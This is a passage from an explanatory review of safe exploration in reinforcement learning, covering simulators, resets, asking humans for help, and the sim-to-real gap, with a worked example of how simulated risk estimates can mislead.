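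All of this depends on the agent noticing that a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume the agent measures distances perfectly, and they describe reliable detection of unfamiliar situations as a major open problem. The mentor also has to be available in time, which Liaw and Plaut consider impractical if each of many AI systems needs its own supervisor.

### Simulators and resets

Bold exploration is acceptable in a simulator because a crash there destroys nothing. This matters a great deal for deep reinforcement learning. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a standard deep agent makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. In a video game, these mistakes waste only computing time.

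Resets do something similar in the real world, but somebody has to carry them out. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy that returns the robot to its starting position. If the estimated chance of returning falls too low, the robot abandons its attempt before it reaches a state it can't get back from. This greatly reduced the number of manual resets, though the robot still needs experience before its estimates are reliable. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns to recognise states it can't leave on its own, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table, and asks a person to step in. Such a mistake is irreversible for the robot but takes the person only a minute to fix. Early and late violations can then be compared in the usual way, measured by the person's time.

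Risk estimates from simulation are only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose a robot's chance of a fatal accident per trip is one in 100,000 in simulation but one in 1,000 in reality, because the real floor is more slippery. The simulator predicts a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 trips, but the true chance is 37%. Running another million simulated trips would measure the simulator's accident rate more precisely but provide no information about the real floor.

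*SPiDR* (2025) trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, with properties such as friction varied at random. It uses these versions to estimate the gap between simulation and reality, and adds that estimate to the policy's predicted cost. A policy with a predicted cost of 4 would fail a limit of 5 if the estimated gap added 2. The method transferred safely to two real robot tasks without using any real-world data for training. It can't protect against a difference that none of the simulated versions comes close to, such as a type of obstacle the designer never thought of.

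An alternative is to adjust the policy during deployment. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), the agent changes how much risk it accepts as it runs. This helps with gradual differences, such as worn tyres, but not when the first sign of a mismatch is a fatal crash.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, and suggests learning about dangers in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in reality. The agent can still explore freely where even the worst action does limited or repairable harm. For example, a self-driving car could practise at walking speed in a fenced yard lined with foam blocks. It would learn how its brakes behave on a wet surface at low speed, but not at motorway speed.
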